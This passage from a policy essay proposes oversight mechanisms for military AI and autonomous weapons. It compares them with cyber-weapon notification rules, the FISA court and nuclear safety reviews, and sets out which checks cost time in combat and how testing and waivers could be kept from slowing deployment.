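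Cyber weapons offer a closer precedent. A 2017 law requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees within 48 hours of using one, except in training or covert action, and to send them the results of its legal reviews every quarter. Congress could require similar notice when the military first uses a new kind of autonomous weapon, or when a targeting system contributes to a serious mistake. The military would not have to wait for permission, and the reports could stay classified.

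Judges can work in secret too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, decides whether the government may spy on suspected foreign agents in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the surveillance immediately and apply to the court within seven days. A ban on domestic AI surveillance that allowed exceptions could use the same arrangement, so that officials could act on an urgent threat before seeking the court's approval.

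The court rejected only 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, so critics call it a rubber stamp, though that may be unfair because judges also send applications back for changes. In 2011 the court found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and ruled part of the programme unconstitutional. But the judges usually hear only the government's side, which makes errors harder to spot. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to watch a former adviser to Trump's first presidential campaign. A court for military AI would need an independent expert to argue against the government.

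Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that strict safety reviews are compatible with speed. Specialists study each weapon for years before it enters service. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million. These reviews don't slow a launch because specialists finish them long before a president gives the order.

Outsiders have also taken part in these reviews. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with clearances, led by Sidney Drell, to examine the safety of the American nuclear arsenal. Earlier that year the heads of the weapons laboratories had warned about one of the Air Force's nuclear missiles, and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had removed it from bombers on alert. The physicists published an unclassified version of their report that December. If outside scientists can inspect a nuclear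 warhead without revealing its design, they can presumably inspect a targeting program too.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A warhead design may stay the same for 30 years, while the Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of their release. Nuclear engineers can also study a bomb's switches and explosives to work out how it might fail, but nobody understands a large AI model well enough to do the same. Testers relying on trials alone would need about three million runs without a failure to support a one-in-a-million standard, and even those runs might not resemble the next war. The military can use independent reviewers for AI, as it does in nuclear safety, but they can't yet provide the same certainty.

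### When a check costs time

Some checks cause more delay than others, though defence officials often talk as if they all caused the same amount. In October, when Hegseth issued new orders on stopping enemy drones, a spokesperson for the task force responsible said it wouldn't accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. That is a fair complaint about paperwork that keeps a working defence from a base under attack, but it hardly applies to a test that engineers finished the year before or a report that officers send two days after a battle.

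| Check | When it happens | Time lost in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a weapon | Before purchase | None |
| Operational test | Before use and after major updates | None, though a new version may arrive late |
| Automatic record of targeting data | During an attack | Almost none |
| Human approval of a planned strike on a building | Before the attack | Minutes, usually affordable |
| Human approval of each shot at an incoming missile | During the attack | Possibly all the time available |
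| Report to Congress | Within 48 hours afterwards | None |

Human approval of each attack is the only form of oversight that slows soldiers who are already fighting, and how much the delay matters depends on the target. If a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away, the missile will arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or about 28 seconds at 900. If the crew needed half a minute to approve each shot, the faster missile would hit the ship before they could fire. A weapons factory will still be there in ten minutes, so there is much less reason to rush a strike on one.

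Jammed drones are a harder case. CSIS notes that most drones depend on a constant link to their operator, which an enemy can cut by jamming. A drone that chooses its own targets could keep working after losing the link, but its operator couldn't call it back. The Senate draft's requirement that people be able to supervise and stop a weapon could therefore rule out some drones in the conditions where soldiers most need them. A workable alternative would be to limit the area, time and kinds of target in advance, and make the drone end its mission when it reaches any of those limits. This would be reasonable over a minefield full of tanks but much less so over a town.

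Testing weapons before they enter service can also be too slow in a long war. If a review takes 60 days and the enemy changes its jamming every 30, each new version will be out of date before soldiers receive it. CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", since Russia is already using fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from each attack. It proposes that American forces experiment in training and exercises, where mistakes are less likely to kill anyone.

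Reviewers could avoid much of the delay by approving a range of updates in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration already does for some medical devices that use AI. Under this approach, a drone maker could improve its product's resistance to jamming within tested limits without a new review, but would need one before letting the drone attack a new kind of target. Directive 3000.09 is similar in that it requires another senior review only when a changed weapon "substantially" differs from the approved one.

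For real emergencies, Congress could keep the deputy secretary's waiver but make it expire after 60 days unless the testing office had examined the weapon. Soldiers who needed the weapon would get it immediately, and the committees would learn of the waiver within 48 hours. The testers would have data from the weapon's first weeks in combat, which would be more informative than data from most exercises.
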